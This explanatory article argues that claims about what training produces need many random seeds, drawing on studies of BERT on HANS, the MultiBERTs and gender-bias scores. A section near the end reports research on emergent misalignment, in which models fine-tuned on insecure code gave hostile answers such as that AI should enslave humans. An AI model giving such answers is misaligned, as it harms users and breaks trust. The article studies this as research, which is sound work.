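# Variation between random seeds as the baseline for explaining what neural networks learn

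## Why a claim about training needs repeated runs

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the network does well on a set of examples. Nobody writes the network's behaviour by hand, so researchers who want to know why it has some property often study its training. In a retraining contrast, they train one network with a certain ingredient, such as a particular kind of text in the data, and another without it. If the two networks differ, they attribute the difference to the ingredient.

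Training also involves chance, because the weights start at random values and the examples arrive in a random order. The random seed is the number that fixes such choices, and a run is the training of one network from one seed. The condition is everything that stays the same while the seed varies, including the data, architecture, objective, and settings such as the learning rate. Two runs of the same condition with different seeds produce different networks, which may differ in the property the researcher wants to explain.

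Suppose that half of all runs acquire a property, whether or not the ingredient is present. A researcher trains one network with the ingredient and one without. Four results are equally likely: both networks have the property, neither has it, only the first has it, or only the second has it. The networks differ in two of these four cases, so half the time an ingredient with no effect will seem to produce or prevent the property. In general, if a share *p* of runs acquires the property under both conditions, the two networks will differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is still 18 per cent when *p* is 0.1 or 0.9. Measuring the networks more carefully does not help, because the difference between them is real and the error is in attributing it to the ingredient.

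Outcomes like these, where runs fall into two separate clusters, are bimodal, and the mean describes them badly. If half the runs follow a rule on every test item and the other half follow it on none, the average score is 50 per cent, but no network scores near that. When scores bunch around a single value, the mean and the standard deviation (roughly, how far a typical run lies from the mean) describe them well enough.

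Repeated runs are easy to skip. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers first compared training recipes by their scores, assuming without testing that the same recipe would get the same score twice. When they reran a recipe and changed only the seed, the variation due to training was about twice as large as the usual error bar, which accounts only for the limited number of test questions.

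Researchers commonly stop at one run because more would be too expensive. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether a preliminary stage of training on synthetic data improves a language model. Its main experiments have one run per configuration because computing power was limited, but the researchers trained two more seeds for one configuration with 3 billion parameters. For every category of downstream task, the effect had the same direction in all three seeds. On BLiMP, a test of grammatical knowledge, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 across seeds, while the baseline scores alone varied by 1.6 points. With only one seed, the researchers could have reported either a small harm to grammar or a small benefit, depending on the seed.

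### What a seed fixes

*Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) lists the sources of randomness in training. A seed can fix the initial weights, the shuffling of the data, random alterations to the examples such as flipped images, and dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of the network during training. But cuDNN, a library that carries out much of the arithmetic on NVIDIA's chips, by default returns very slightly different results from one execution to the next, and a seed cannot control this. Users can turn the behaviour off, which reduced speed by about 15 per cent in the paper's test.

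A seed identifies a training run only together with the machine and the software. One cause is rounding. A computer rounds after each addition, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* and *a* + (*b* + *c*) can differ in the last digit, and a graphics chip that splits a long sum across thousands of parallel lanes may combine the pieces in a different order from another chip. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) defines a computation as deterministic if it gives the same result every time on the same machine, and as reproducible if it gives the same result, bit for bit, on different hardware. A computation can therefore be deterministic without being reproducible. An ordinary processor, an NVIDIA chip and an Apple chip also produce three different sequences of random numbers from the same seed. The documentation for PyTorch, a widely used training library, does not guarantee identical results across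 releases or platforms (*Reproducibility*, 2026).

Even a difference in the last digit can change the outcome of training. Summers and Dinneen trained a small image classifier 100 times for each source of randomness, holding the others fixed. The standard deviation in accuracy was 0.23 percentage points when only the initial weights varied, 0.25 when only the order of the data varied, and 0.22 when only cuDNN's rounding varied. With all sources varying together, it was 0.26. They then changed a single weight by the smallest amount that the number format allows. After three passes through the data, the altered network's accuracy differed from the original's by more than ten percentage points. Over many such trials, this one-bit change produced nearly as much variation in the finished networks as all the other sources combined. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) has a similar result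 for a language model of 300 million parameters, though from only five runs per source. The standard deviation of the final loss (the model's error in predicting text) was 0.0076 with only the initial weights varying, 0.0072 with only the data order varying, and 0.0082 with both. The sources do not add up as independent contributions would, and any one of them is enough to change how a run turns out.

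This limits the damage from a common mistake, leaving the data order unchanged between seeds, but the mistake is still worth checking for. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a paper on a multimodal language model, the seed controlled the initial weights and dropout but not the data shuffling, so all three "seeds" saw the examples in the same order.

Engineers can now repeat some large training runs exactly. Donaghy and colleagues released a language model of about a billion parameters, along with tools to recompute any step of its training bit for bit on ordinary hardware. The training system of DeepSeek-V4, a frontier Chinese model, is deterministic from end to end, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026). Exact repeats are valuable for auditing, but they help little when comparing models retrained under different conditions, because they give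 the same result every time. Using the same seed for both conditions doesn't solve the problem either. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) points out that the seed may happen to give one method a favourable starting point or batch order.

### Two stages, two seeds

Most language models go through two stages of training. Pretraining teaches the network to predict a very large body of text, and fine-tuning then trains it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular task. Each stage has its own seed. McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. Every copy started from the same pretrained weights, so the experiment could measure only the effect of the fine-tuning seed.

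The first can matter much more. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, built an artificial world of 5,175 cities and pretrained 278 small networks on statements about their geometry, such as the distance between two cities. The networks were never given coordinates. They differed only in initial weights and data order, and their final pretraining losses were within 5 per cent of one another. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each network on a new task, finding the angle between two lines that each joined a pair of cities. In every training example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere.

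In-distribution testing uses held-out examples that resemble the training data. Yang and Park also tested the networks on questions that mixed cities from the two groups. This is out-of-distribution testing, because the questions differ from the training data in a known way. The median network answered 89 per cent of the in-distribution questions correctly. Out-of-distribution accuracy ranged from 7 to 50 per cent depending on the pretraining seed, and 216 of the 278 networks scored no higher than the range Yang and Park treat as failure. They then fine-tuned seven of the pretrained networks with fourteen different seeds each. Changing the fine-tuning seed made much difference only to networks near the borderline between success and failure. A researcher who had fine-tuned one pretrained network fourteen times would have found stable results, without learning that another pretraining seed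 gave quite different ones.

Starting weights alone did not explain why some networks scored well. When the researchers combined the initial weights of each of ten runs with the data orders of the others, a run's original score did not predict how well either its weights or its data order worked when paired with another run's.

### The network and the recipe

*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021), which released twenty-five BERTs pretrained from different seeds, distinguishes an artifact, one particular trained network, from a procedure, the training recipe that produced it and could have produced many others. "This network has property P" is a claim about an artifact, and the evidence for it comes from testing that network. More test items strengthen that evidence, but networks trained from other seeds do not. "This training produces P" is a claim about a procedure, so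 the evidence for it is how often or how strongly P appears over many runs. A single network is only one sample of the procedure, however many items it is tested on.

For testing and monitoring a network in use, only the deployed network matters. If it gives dangerous advice, it doesn't help its users that nine networks trained from other seeds would not have done so. But a claim about why the network has a property P also concerns other training runs. To say that the network has P because of some ingredient in its training is to say that training without that ingredient would have produced a network without P. Anyone making such a claim still has to settle which other runs it covers.

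In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) ask how a specific model would have behaved if it had been trained on different data. They compare it with a run that has the same initial weights, data order and other random choices, so only the data can account for a change. The question is coherent, and their method answers it well. For a small image classifier, they predicted the effect of deleting random 1 per cent portions of the training set. Their predictions correlated at 0.96 with the results of retraining, compared with 0.25 for existing methods.

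Ilyas and Engstrom's single-model method gives an answer for only one set of random choices. If an ingredient matters under one seed but not the next, it made a difference in the first run, but training with it does not generally produce P. The method also needs training to be smooth, meaning that small changes in the weight given to each example have well-behaved effects. Many standard training routines are not smooth, though engineers can often build a version that is. In an ordinary routine, Summers and Dinneen's one-bit experiment raises a problem for any same-seed comparison, because removing the ingredient perturbs the run, and even an insignificant perturbation can change the result. To separate the two effects, the researcher has to measure what insignificant changes do, which is close to measuring seed-to-seed variability. Ilyas and Engstrom note that averaging their single-model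 answers over many seeds gives an answer about the training procedure.

In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) treat each run as one draw from a distribution of possible networks, which the training data shapes. The effect of any part of the data is the change it makes to that distribution, which need not be a shift in the mean. In one small regression problem, removing a certain data point changed the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs, an effect that comparing one run with the point to one run without it could not detect.

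### Equal on the test set, different elsewhere

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) argued in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that a network's ordinary test score often doesn't reveal these differences. They call a training pipeline underspecified when it could return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. If those predictors behave differently on other data, nothing in the pipeline ensures that it returns the one its designers wanted, and the result depends on arbitrary details such as the seed.

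Their simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic, in which *β* is the rate at which infected people transmit the disease and *D* is the number of days they stay infectious. Early on, infections grow exponentially at the rate *β* − 1/*D*, so early case counts determine only that difference. The pairs *β* = 0.3, *D* = 10 and *β* = 0.7, *D* = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2 a day and fit the early data equally well. Yet the first pair implies a peak with about 30 per cent of the population infected at once, and the second a peak below 5 per cent. A fitting program will return one pair or the other depending on where its search began.

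D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet photographs, changing only the random seed. They then ran stress tests, which check behaviour that the ordinary test set does not. On ordinary test images, mean accuracy was 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, the mean fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on pixelated ones. The spread also depended on the type of damage, and was only 0.3 points when brightness was altered.

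The usual explanation for the fall in the mean is that the training data contained little to prepare a network for pixelation. If that were the whole explanation, identically trained networks should fail in the same way and to the same degree. It doesn't account for the spread in their scores, which is what matters for a retraining contrast. If the scores follow a roughly bell-shaped curve, two ResNet-50s from the same recipe will differ by about 2.7 points on average on the pixelated images, and by about a tenth of a point on the ordinary ones. A three-point gap under pixelation between one network trained with a new ingredient and one trained without it would therefore be unsurprising even if the ingredient had no effect.

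Later work by Jordan (2023), *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, found a sharper contrast between the two kinds of test. Much of the in-distribution spread came from which images happened to be in the test set. Jordan trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10, a smaller image collection, and split its test set in two. The quarter of networks that did best on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points. After a correction for the limited size of the test set, 1,000 classifiers trained on ImageNet had a standard deviation of just 0.034 points on ordinary images, but 0.257 points on ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of drawings of the same kinds of object. So for well-behaved image training, the seed barely changes how well a network performs on the task it was trained on, but it does change how well the network performs on different data. Jordan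 could not explain why the variation appears when the data shifts.

D'Amour and colleagues wrote that the result of a stress test on one network applies only to that network, and that comparing architectures or learning algorithms requires training with several seeds. Medical imaging researchers have since begun to include variance between seeds in their statistics. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds a term for this variance to the calculation of whether one model outperforms another, which in simulations increases the evidence needed to claim that it does.

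## One hundred fine-tuned copies of BERT

In natural language inference, a network receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis (if the premise is true, so is the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me", while a premise about living in Carrollton leaves open whether the speaker has a house there. MNLI, a common training set for the task, contains 392,702 such pairs.

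BERT gets about 84 per cent of MNLI's held-out pairs right. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that networks reached such scores partly through shortcuts. When all the words of the hypothesis also appear in the premise, the answer is entailment for 2,158 pairs in MNLI's training set and not for 261, so a network that answered "entailment" whenever the words matched would usually be right. McCoy and colleagues built a test called HANS to find out whether networks rely on three such shortcuts, or heuristics.

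| Heuristic | Assumption | Premise | Mistake that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any sentence built from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken string of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent | A premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

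HANS has thirty sentence templates, each with 1,000 examples, and ten templates for each heuristic. The heuristic gives the right answer for half of the templates and the wrong answer for the rest. The two labels are entailment and non-entailment, so random guessing scores 50 per cent. On a sample of the test, three linguists averaged 97 per cent. Crowd workers averaged 76 per cent, and did about equally well on both labels.

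McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen tested a BERT model that did well when the heuristics gave the right answer and badly when they gave the wrong one. It scored 0 per cent on a template that swaps subject and object, as in "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators". Earlier work had found that BERT could tell subjects from objects, so the researchers concluded that MNLI had not made it clear how to use that information for inference.

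### The same recipe a hundred times

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. Every run started from the same pretrained weights and went through the data three times. The seed determined only the order of the examples and the initial weights of the classifier, a small final layer that turns BERT's output into one of the three labels.

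The runs performed almost identically on MNLI's held-out pairs. Their accuracy ranged from 83.6 to 84.8 per cent, and on average two runs gave the same label to 93.1 per cent of the pairs. All 100 runs were right on the same 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs and wrong on another 526.

The results on HANS were different. The table compares the BERT from *Right for the Wrong Reasons* with the 100 later runs on six of the templates where a heuristic gives the wrong answer. The first five templates test the lexical overlap heuristic, and the last tests the constituent heuristic. Figures are percentages of correct answers, except the standard deviations, which are in percentage points.

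| Template | Earlier BERT | Lowest of 100 | Highest of 100 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | 0 | 0 | 66 | 19 | 17 |
| Prepositional phrase | 25 | 4 | 76 | 41 | 18 |
| Relative clause | 18 | 9 | 67 | 33 | 14 |
| Conjunction | 39 | 12 | 72 | 45 | 15 |
| Passive | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Clause after "if" or "unless" | 50 | 14 | 70 | 41 | 12 |

The most accurate run on the subject-object swap, a very simple distinction for a person, scored 66.2 per cent. Some runs that differed from it only in the seed scored near zero.

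Scores on much of HANS varied little between runs. Where the heuristics give the right answer, every run averaged at least 93 per cent for each heuristic. Some failures were just as stable. No run exceeded 4 per cent on passives, such as "The senators were helped by the managers" followed by "The senators helped the managers". None exceeded 3 per cent on sentences with "or", such as "The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author", which doesn't establish that the athletes saw the author.

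Averaging over templates can hide variation between the copies. McCoy, Min and Linzen describe five of HANS's six broad categories, all except lexical overlap, as reasonably consistent. In one of the five, which contains the templates where the constituent heuristic fails, average accuracy ranged only from 3 to 24 per cent across the copies. But accuracy ranged from 14 to 70 per cent on one of its templates, where the clause follows "if" or "unless", and from 2 to 42 per cent on another, where the clause follows a verb such as "said". Accuracy on two other templates never exceeded 3 per cent, which kept the average low.

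### Could a finite test set produce the spread?

Any score on a limited number of questions depends partly on luck. Suppose that all 100 runs had the same underlying accuracy on the subject-object swap, 19 per cent, and that each answered each of the 1,000 examples independently. The binomial formula gives the standard deviation of their scores:

√(0.19 × 0.81 / 1,000) ≈ 0.012

The expected standard deviation is 1.2 percentage points, so nearly all of the runs would score between about 16 and 22 per cent. The actual standard deviation was 17 points, and the scores ranged from 0 to 66 per cent.

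On in-distribution tests, luck matters much more, as it did for Jordan's image classifiers. The correction that Jordan applied to them works as follows. For each test example *i*, let *ε*ᵢ be the share of runs that get it wrong. Suppose also that errors are independent, meaning that a run's mistake on one example says nothing about whether the same run will get another wrong. The variance of the error rate over runs on a test of *n* examples is then

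(1/*n*²) Σ *ε*ᵢ(1 − *ε*ᵢ).

Two images from CIFAR-10 illustrate the assumption that errors on different images are independent. Of 60,000 networks, 36.2 per cent classified the first correctly and 60.7 per cent the second. Under that assumption, 21.97 per cent would classify both correctly, and 21.83 per cent did.

To estimate how much runs really differ, Jordan subtracts the independent-error variance from the observed variance and multiplies the difference by *n*/(*n* − 1). The result is the average covariance between errors on two different examples. It is large when runs that fail on one example also tend to fail on others, as they would if some runs were truly worse than others, and close to zero when each run has its own scattered mistakes.

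Jordan applied this to BERT by fine-tuning two sizes of the model 1,000 times each on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences are paraphrases. For BERT-Base, the standard deviation of the test score was 0.80 points before the correction and 0.21 after it, so more than nine-tenths of the variance was test-set noise. The 15 per cent of seeds that scored best on the validation set beat the average by only 0.09 points on the test set. For BERT-Large, the correction reduced the standard deviation only from 2.24 points to 2.08, because its fine-tuning is unstable and some runs really are much worse.

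The same correction can be roughly applied to the 100 MNLI runs using the published figures. Two runs label a sentence pair differently 6.9 per cent of the time on average, and only then can one be right and the other wrong, so independent errors can contribute a standard deviation of at most 0.19 points. A range of 1.2 points over 100 runs suggests a total standard deviation of about 0.24, if the scores are roughly bell-shaped. Noise could therefore account for up to about 60 per cent of the variance in MNLI accuracy, and a researcher who picked the seed with the best MNLI score would gain very little.

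The correction changes almost nothing for the subject-object swap. The independent-error variance is never larger than the binomial variance for the same average accuracy, so the noise is at most 1.2 points. Removing it leaves √(0.17² − 0.012²), which still rounds to 17 points. Jordan's argument also does not cover out-of-distribution tests such as HANS. The assumption of independent errors is poor there, because a network that ignores which noun is the subject will get one swapped sentence after another wrong.

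All 1,000 examples in this calculation follow one grammatical template, so the result shows that the runs differ on sentences of that form, not that some runs have a better grasp of syntax in general. The passive sentences are a reason for caution, because they also depend on who did what to whom and every run failed them.

### What one run would have shown

A researcher who fine-tuned only one copy would have reached a confident conclusion about BERT and syntax that depended on the seed. A score of 0 per cent on the swap would suggest that BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, does not use the difference between subject and object, while a score of 66 per cent would suggest that it often does. Either conclusion would be accurate for that copy but wrong about what the training produces. The researcher's conclusion about passives would have held for all 100 copies.

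The explanation in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, that MNLI gives too little guidance, still holds in modified form: training on MNLI sometimes teaches a network to use word order and sometimes doesn't. McCoy, Min and Linzen think that training has many equally attractive end points and that the one a network reaches depends on the seed. They suggest that architectures with stronger built-in biases, or training data with more varied grammar, would reduce the variation.

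The 100 runs also provide a baseline for three retraining contrasts in the earlier paper.

The researchers trained a second BERT with "neutral" and "contradiction" merged into a single label. On examples where the lexical overlap heuristic fails, the first BERT averaged 16 per cent and the second 4 per cent. This 12-point gap is weak evidence that merging the labels makes BERT rely more on the heuristic. Over the 100 runs, scores in this category had a standard deviation of 12 points, so two runs of the same recipe would typically differ by about 13. The paper sensibly calls the two sets of results similar.

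They also added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, and BERT's score on MNLI itself rose from 84.1 to 84.4 per cent. This gain, too, is about what a new seed could produce.

The effect of these examples on HANS was much larger. In one experiment the researchers left several templates, including the subject-object swap, out of the extra data and then tested BERT on them. It scored 100 per cent on the swap, whereas none of the 100 ordinary runs exceeded 66 per cent. If the extra data had no effect, a further run would have only a 1 in 101 chance of scoring higher than all of them. The 100 ordinary runs were needed to show that the effect was large enough to detect with a single run.

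### Straight lines between networks

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) looked for signs of these differences in the weights of the same 100 networks. Their method treats each possible setting of the weights as a point in a space with one dimension per weight. The loss is the height of the landscape at that point, and training moves the network downhill. The question is whether all 100 runs ended in the same valley.

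To compare two networks with weights *θ*_A and *θ*_B, the researchers mixed them in varying proportions:

*θ*_α = *αθ*_A + (1 − *α*)*θ*_B

At *α* = 0.5, for example, every weight is the average of the two originals. Juneja and colleagues raised *α* from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and measured each mixture's loss on MNLI pairs, with no further training. Two networks are linearly mode connected if the loss on the straight line between them never rises above that of the originals. If it does rise, there is a barrier between them, whose height is the largest amount by which a mixture's loss exceeds the corresponding mixture of the two original losses. The researchers used the highest barrier on any stretch of the line as the distance between two networks, which also detects a brief rise in loss on a line where the loss otherwise falls steadily.

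Earlier research on image classifiers had found that networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights were linearly connected, but not all of the BERTs were. Juneja and colleagues first took the five runs that scored best on examples where lexical overlap fails and the five that scored worst. The networks were well connected within each group, but the loss rose between the groups. Using only the loss on MNLI, they then measured the distance between every pair of the 100 runs and sorted the runs into two clusters. The larger cluster had 88 runs, which averaged 30.1 per cent on the lexical overlap examples, with a standard deviation of 11.0 points. The 12 runs in the smaller cluster averaged 9.6 per cent, and none scored above 16.

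The clusters were therefore related to how the runs behaved on data not used to form them. But the difference between clusters accounts for only about 29 per cent of the variance in lexical overlap scores, calculated from the cluster sizes, means and standard deviations. The rest lies within the clusters, nearly all of it in the larger one. Juneja and colleagues also found that behaviour changed gradually towards the boundary between clusters. So the 100 runs are not cleanly bimodal, and a run's cluster doesn't determine its score.

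Networks in the larger cluster tended to follow the constituent heuristic, which requires some sensitivity to sentence structure, so they had not simply learned the task properly. Those in the smaller cluster behaved more like a bag of words, a model that ignores word order. They often did better than the larger cluster on examples where the constituent heuristic fails, probably because they had not learned enough syntax to follow it. The scores are also complicated by a trade-off, since runs that more often recognised non-entailment tended to do worse on examples where entailment was correct. The loss was small, and even the worst run got 93 per cent of the entailed lexical overlap examples right.

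The clusters are separated only along straight lines. Juneja and colleagues connected networks from different clusters by curved paths on which the MNLI loss stayed nearly constant. But training does not seem to follow such paths readily. On a second task, detecting duplicate questions, some runs near the boundary drifted into the better cluster during fine-tuning. Those near the centre of the worse cluster became more firmly settled there, so longer training would not have moved them out.

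The clustering also depends on how the model is pretrained and fine-tuned. RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but a longer and slightly different pretraining, scored better on the lexical overlap examples and showed no clear clusters. Training BERT's classifier alone before fine-tuning the whole network largely removed the clusters too. A change to training can therefore alter both the average score and the spread between runs, and comparing one network from each condition cannot separate these effects.

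All of this variation arose after pretraining. McCoy, Min and Linzen expected even more variation if they also changed the pretraining seed, as Yang and Park did in their experiment with artificial cities.

### Newer language models

Recent fine-tuning experiments rarely include close to 100 runs. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) used five seeds on two standard collections of language tasks. The standard deviation in accuracy was 4.3 points on RTE, an inference task, and 3.6 points on COPA, a test of causal reasoning (variances of 18.2 and 12.8). Jordan's argument applies here because these are in-distribution scores on small tests. COPA's public validation set has only 100 questions, so at 80 per cent accuracy, independent errors could produce a standard deviation of up to 4 points. The COPA figure is therefore weak evidence that some seeds produced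 better models.

A larger benchmark strengthens the case for real differences. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, seed variation exceeded the error bar of ±3.4 points on 1,000 fixed items, and the models produced their answers without random sampling.

The closest recent counterpart to HANS is research on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task changes a model's behaviour far outside that task. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers to 20 per cent of a set of unrelated questions, saying for instance that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers, and training on secure code did not have a similar effect.

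To follow how this develops, Betley and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, with five seeds on insecure code and five on secure code. According to the paper's supplement, they sampled 1,000 answers to each of eight questions. At a misalignment rate of 5 per cent, 8,000 answers give a standard error of about a quarter of a percentage point, which is small enough to reveal even modest differences between seeds. They plot the range over the five seeds as a shaded band around the average but don't list the rate for each run, so the shape of the distribution is unclear.

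Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) searched more directly for alternative outcomes in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They varied the learning schedule of one narrow fine-tuning task, looking for runs that fitted the training data equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere, and found no strong examples. This is some evidence against a split as wide as BERT's on HANS. But because they changed the schedule deliberately, their search cannot replace many runs of one fixed recipe.

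Variation between seeds matters more for comparing the strength of emergent misalignment than for establishing that it exists. A rise from 0 to 20 per cent is large, and other groups have reproduced the effect in many models and datasets. Smaller differences between datasets or models are harder to interpret. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) covers 104 combinations of model and dataset with one fine-tuning seed each, and acknowledges that its error estimates do not fully capture variation between runs. A difference of a few points between two of those combinations could come from the dataset, the model or the seed. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) repeats its experiments with three seeds and reports the mean. Averaging three runs reduces the standard deviation due to the seed by a factor of about 1.7, but the mean alone does not show how large that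 standard deviation was.

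## Twenty-five pretrained BERTs and a test of what reduces gender bias

The 100 fine-tuned BERTs shared one pretraining run, and most other research on BERT relied on the same few published checkpoints (weights saved at some point in a network's training). Sellam and colleagues thought this was too narrow a basis for claims about how BERT's pretraining works, because a finding could hold for those checkpoints but not for other models pretrained the same way.

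They therefore pretrained BERT-Base, a version with about 110 million weights, 25 times from scratch. Each of these MultiBERTs had its own initial weights and its own data order. The rest of the training stayed close to the original BERT's. Each network learned to fill in hidden words in books and Wikipedia articles, and to judge whether one passage followed another. One run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's TPU chips. Because the initial weights and the data order changed together, comparing the MultiBERTs cannot separate their effects. A later family of language models, which includes EleutherAI's *pythia 160m seed1*, has some variants that change only the data order and others that change only the initial weights.

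On most standard tasks, the published BERT scored within the range of the 25 new models. It did better than them at detecting duplicate questions and worse on SQuAD, a question-answering test. These two gaps may not be due to chance, because Sellam and colleagues no longer had the exact original data and trained the new models for two million steps instead of one million.

McCoy, Min and Linzen had expected new pretraining seeds to produce more variation, and in the MultiBERTs they did. Sellam and colleagues fine-tuned the networks on MNLI and counted how often two of them gave different answers. Two networks with the same pretraining seed but different fine-tuning seeds disagreed on 6.4 per cent of MNLI's held-out pairs, and two with different pretraining seeds on 9.9 per cent. On the HANS examples where the heuristics fail, the figures were 11.7 and 18.1 per cent. A new pretraining seed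 therefore raised the rate of disagreement by about half on both tests, but networks with the same pretraining seed already disagreed nearly twice as often on the HANS examples, which are out of distribution. Accuracy on those examples varied by nearly 20 points depending on the pretraining seed.

### Pronouns and occupations

Sellam and colleagues used the networks mainly to study how retraining affects gender bias. They looked at bias in coreference resolution, the task of working out which words in a text refer to the same person or thing. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) introduced a test for this bias called Winogender. In one sentence, a paramedic performs CPR on a passenger "even though she knew it was too late", and "she" is the paramedic. If the ending is "even though she was already dead", "she" is the passenger. Replacing "she"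 with "he" should change neither answer.

Winogender has twelve sentences for each of 60 occupations. The twelve come from combining two templates, two ways of naming the other person ("the passenger" or "someone") and three pronouns ("she", "he" and "they"). Crowd workers gave the intended answer 94.9 per cent of the time.

The bias score takes two steps. For each occupation *o*, let

*b*ₒ = 100 × (share of "she" sentences in which the system picks the occupation − share of "he" sentences in which it does).

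A system that always linked "she" to the nurse and never linked "he" to the nurse would get 100 for that occupation, and one that ignored gender would get 0. The system's overall bias score is the Pearson correlation, *r*, between the 60 values of *b*ₒ and the percentage of women in each occupation according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. It is near 0 if the system's preferences have no linear relation to these percentages, and 1 if they increase with them exactly linearly.

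This score measures how closely the preferences track employment, not how strong they are. Two of the older systems that Rudinger and colleagues tested had the same correlation, 0.31, but one gave different answers for "she" and "he" in 28 per cent of sentence pairs and the other in only 13 per cent. Each occupation has just four "she" sentences and four "he" sentences, so *b*ₒ can move only in steps of 25. Rudinger and colleagues warn that their test can reveal bias but cannot prove a system has none.

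The treatment was counterfactual data augmentation, which changes the text a network learns from. In *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020) swapped gendered words in Wikipedia sentences for their partners, so that "the man who pioneered the church" became "the woman who pioneered the church". If "doctor" appears equally often near "he" and "she", the network is less likely to associate the occupation with one gender. Sellam and colleagues describe the swaps as pronoun swaps, but their data came from Webster and colleagues, whose word list also includes nouns such as "man" and "woman".

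Webster and colleagues had already tested the method by pretraining the larger BERT-Large from scratch on a mixture of original and swapped sentences and comparing it with the published BERT-Large. The bias score fell from 0.37 to 0.25. They gave standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.08, but these came from training the small coreference classifier five times on top of each network, and each condition had only one pretrained network.

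### How much the score varies without any treatment

Sellam and colleagues first measured the bias score on the 25 untreated MultiBERTs. They kept each network's weights fixed and trained a small classifier on top of it to decide whether a pronoun and a noun phrase refer to the same person, repeating this with five classifier seeds. Accuracy on Winogender barely depended on the pretraining seed, averaging 62.6 per cent with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, but the bias score ranged from about 0.1 to about 0.7.

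Some of that range came from the classifiers. To see how much, Sellam and colleagues averaged the five scores for each pretraining seed, and these averages had a standard deviation of 0.11. They then averaged sets of five scores drawn at random from the whole collection, regardless of pretraining seed, and the standard deviation was only 0.05. The two figures would have been about the same if the pretraining seed had made no difference. D'Amour and colleagues had seen the same pattern in an earlier group of BERTs, where pronoun-resolution systems built on the same pretrained network had gender correlations of similar strength, which differed from those of systems built on another network.

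For five of the pretraining seeds, Sellam and colleagues trained 25 more classifiers each. Seed 0 scored 0.368 and seed 1 scored 0.571. The difference of 0.203 had a p-value of 0.009, so a gap that large would rarely arise from the choice of classifiers and test items alone. The two networks do differ, even though their training recipes are identical. If someone had applied a useless treatment before training seed 0 and used seed 1 as the control, the result would have looked like a large and statistically significant reduction in bias. Seed 1 was the outlier among the five, so this pair is not typical, but a researcher with only one network per condition would not know that.

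This spread makes the earlier contrast look like weak evidence. Two networks drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.11 differ by 0.12 on average, the same as the drop that Webster and colleagues found in BERT-Large. More than a fifth of such pairs would show a drop at least that large without any treatment. Webster and colleagues also compared two sizes of ALBERT, a variant of BERT with fewer weights. The two were equally accurate at coreference but had bias scores of 0.28 and 0.50, and the paper's advice to beware of "seemingly innocuous configuration differences" rests on gaps like this one. Seeds 0 and 1 of the MultiBERTs have the same configuration, yet their scores are almost as far apart. The comparison is rough, because BERT-Large and ALBERT may vary less from seed to seed than BERT-Base does. Webster and colleagues also had some supporting evidence, since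 swapping words in ALBERT's training text lowered its score from 0.50 to 0.12.

Bias scores for individual occupations also vary between seeds. *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* (2022) measured bias with sentence templates and found that scores for a list of professions were only weakly correlated between BERTs pretrained with different seeds.

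### Treating all 25 networks

Sellam and colleagues trained each of the 25 networks for another 50,000 steps on the swapped text and then trained five new classifiers on each.

| | Untreated | After continued training on swapped text | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.626 | 0.623 | −0.004 | 0.210 |
| Bias score | 0.423 | 0.261 | −0.162 | 0.001 |

The average bias score fell by more than a third, with no clear change in accuracy. Most individual networks improved, but the treated networks' scores still ranged from about 0.0 to 0.4, overlapping with those of the untreated networks.

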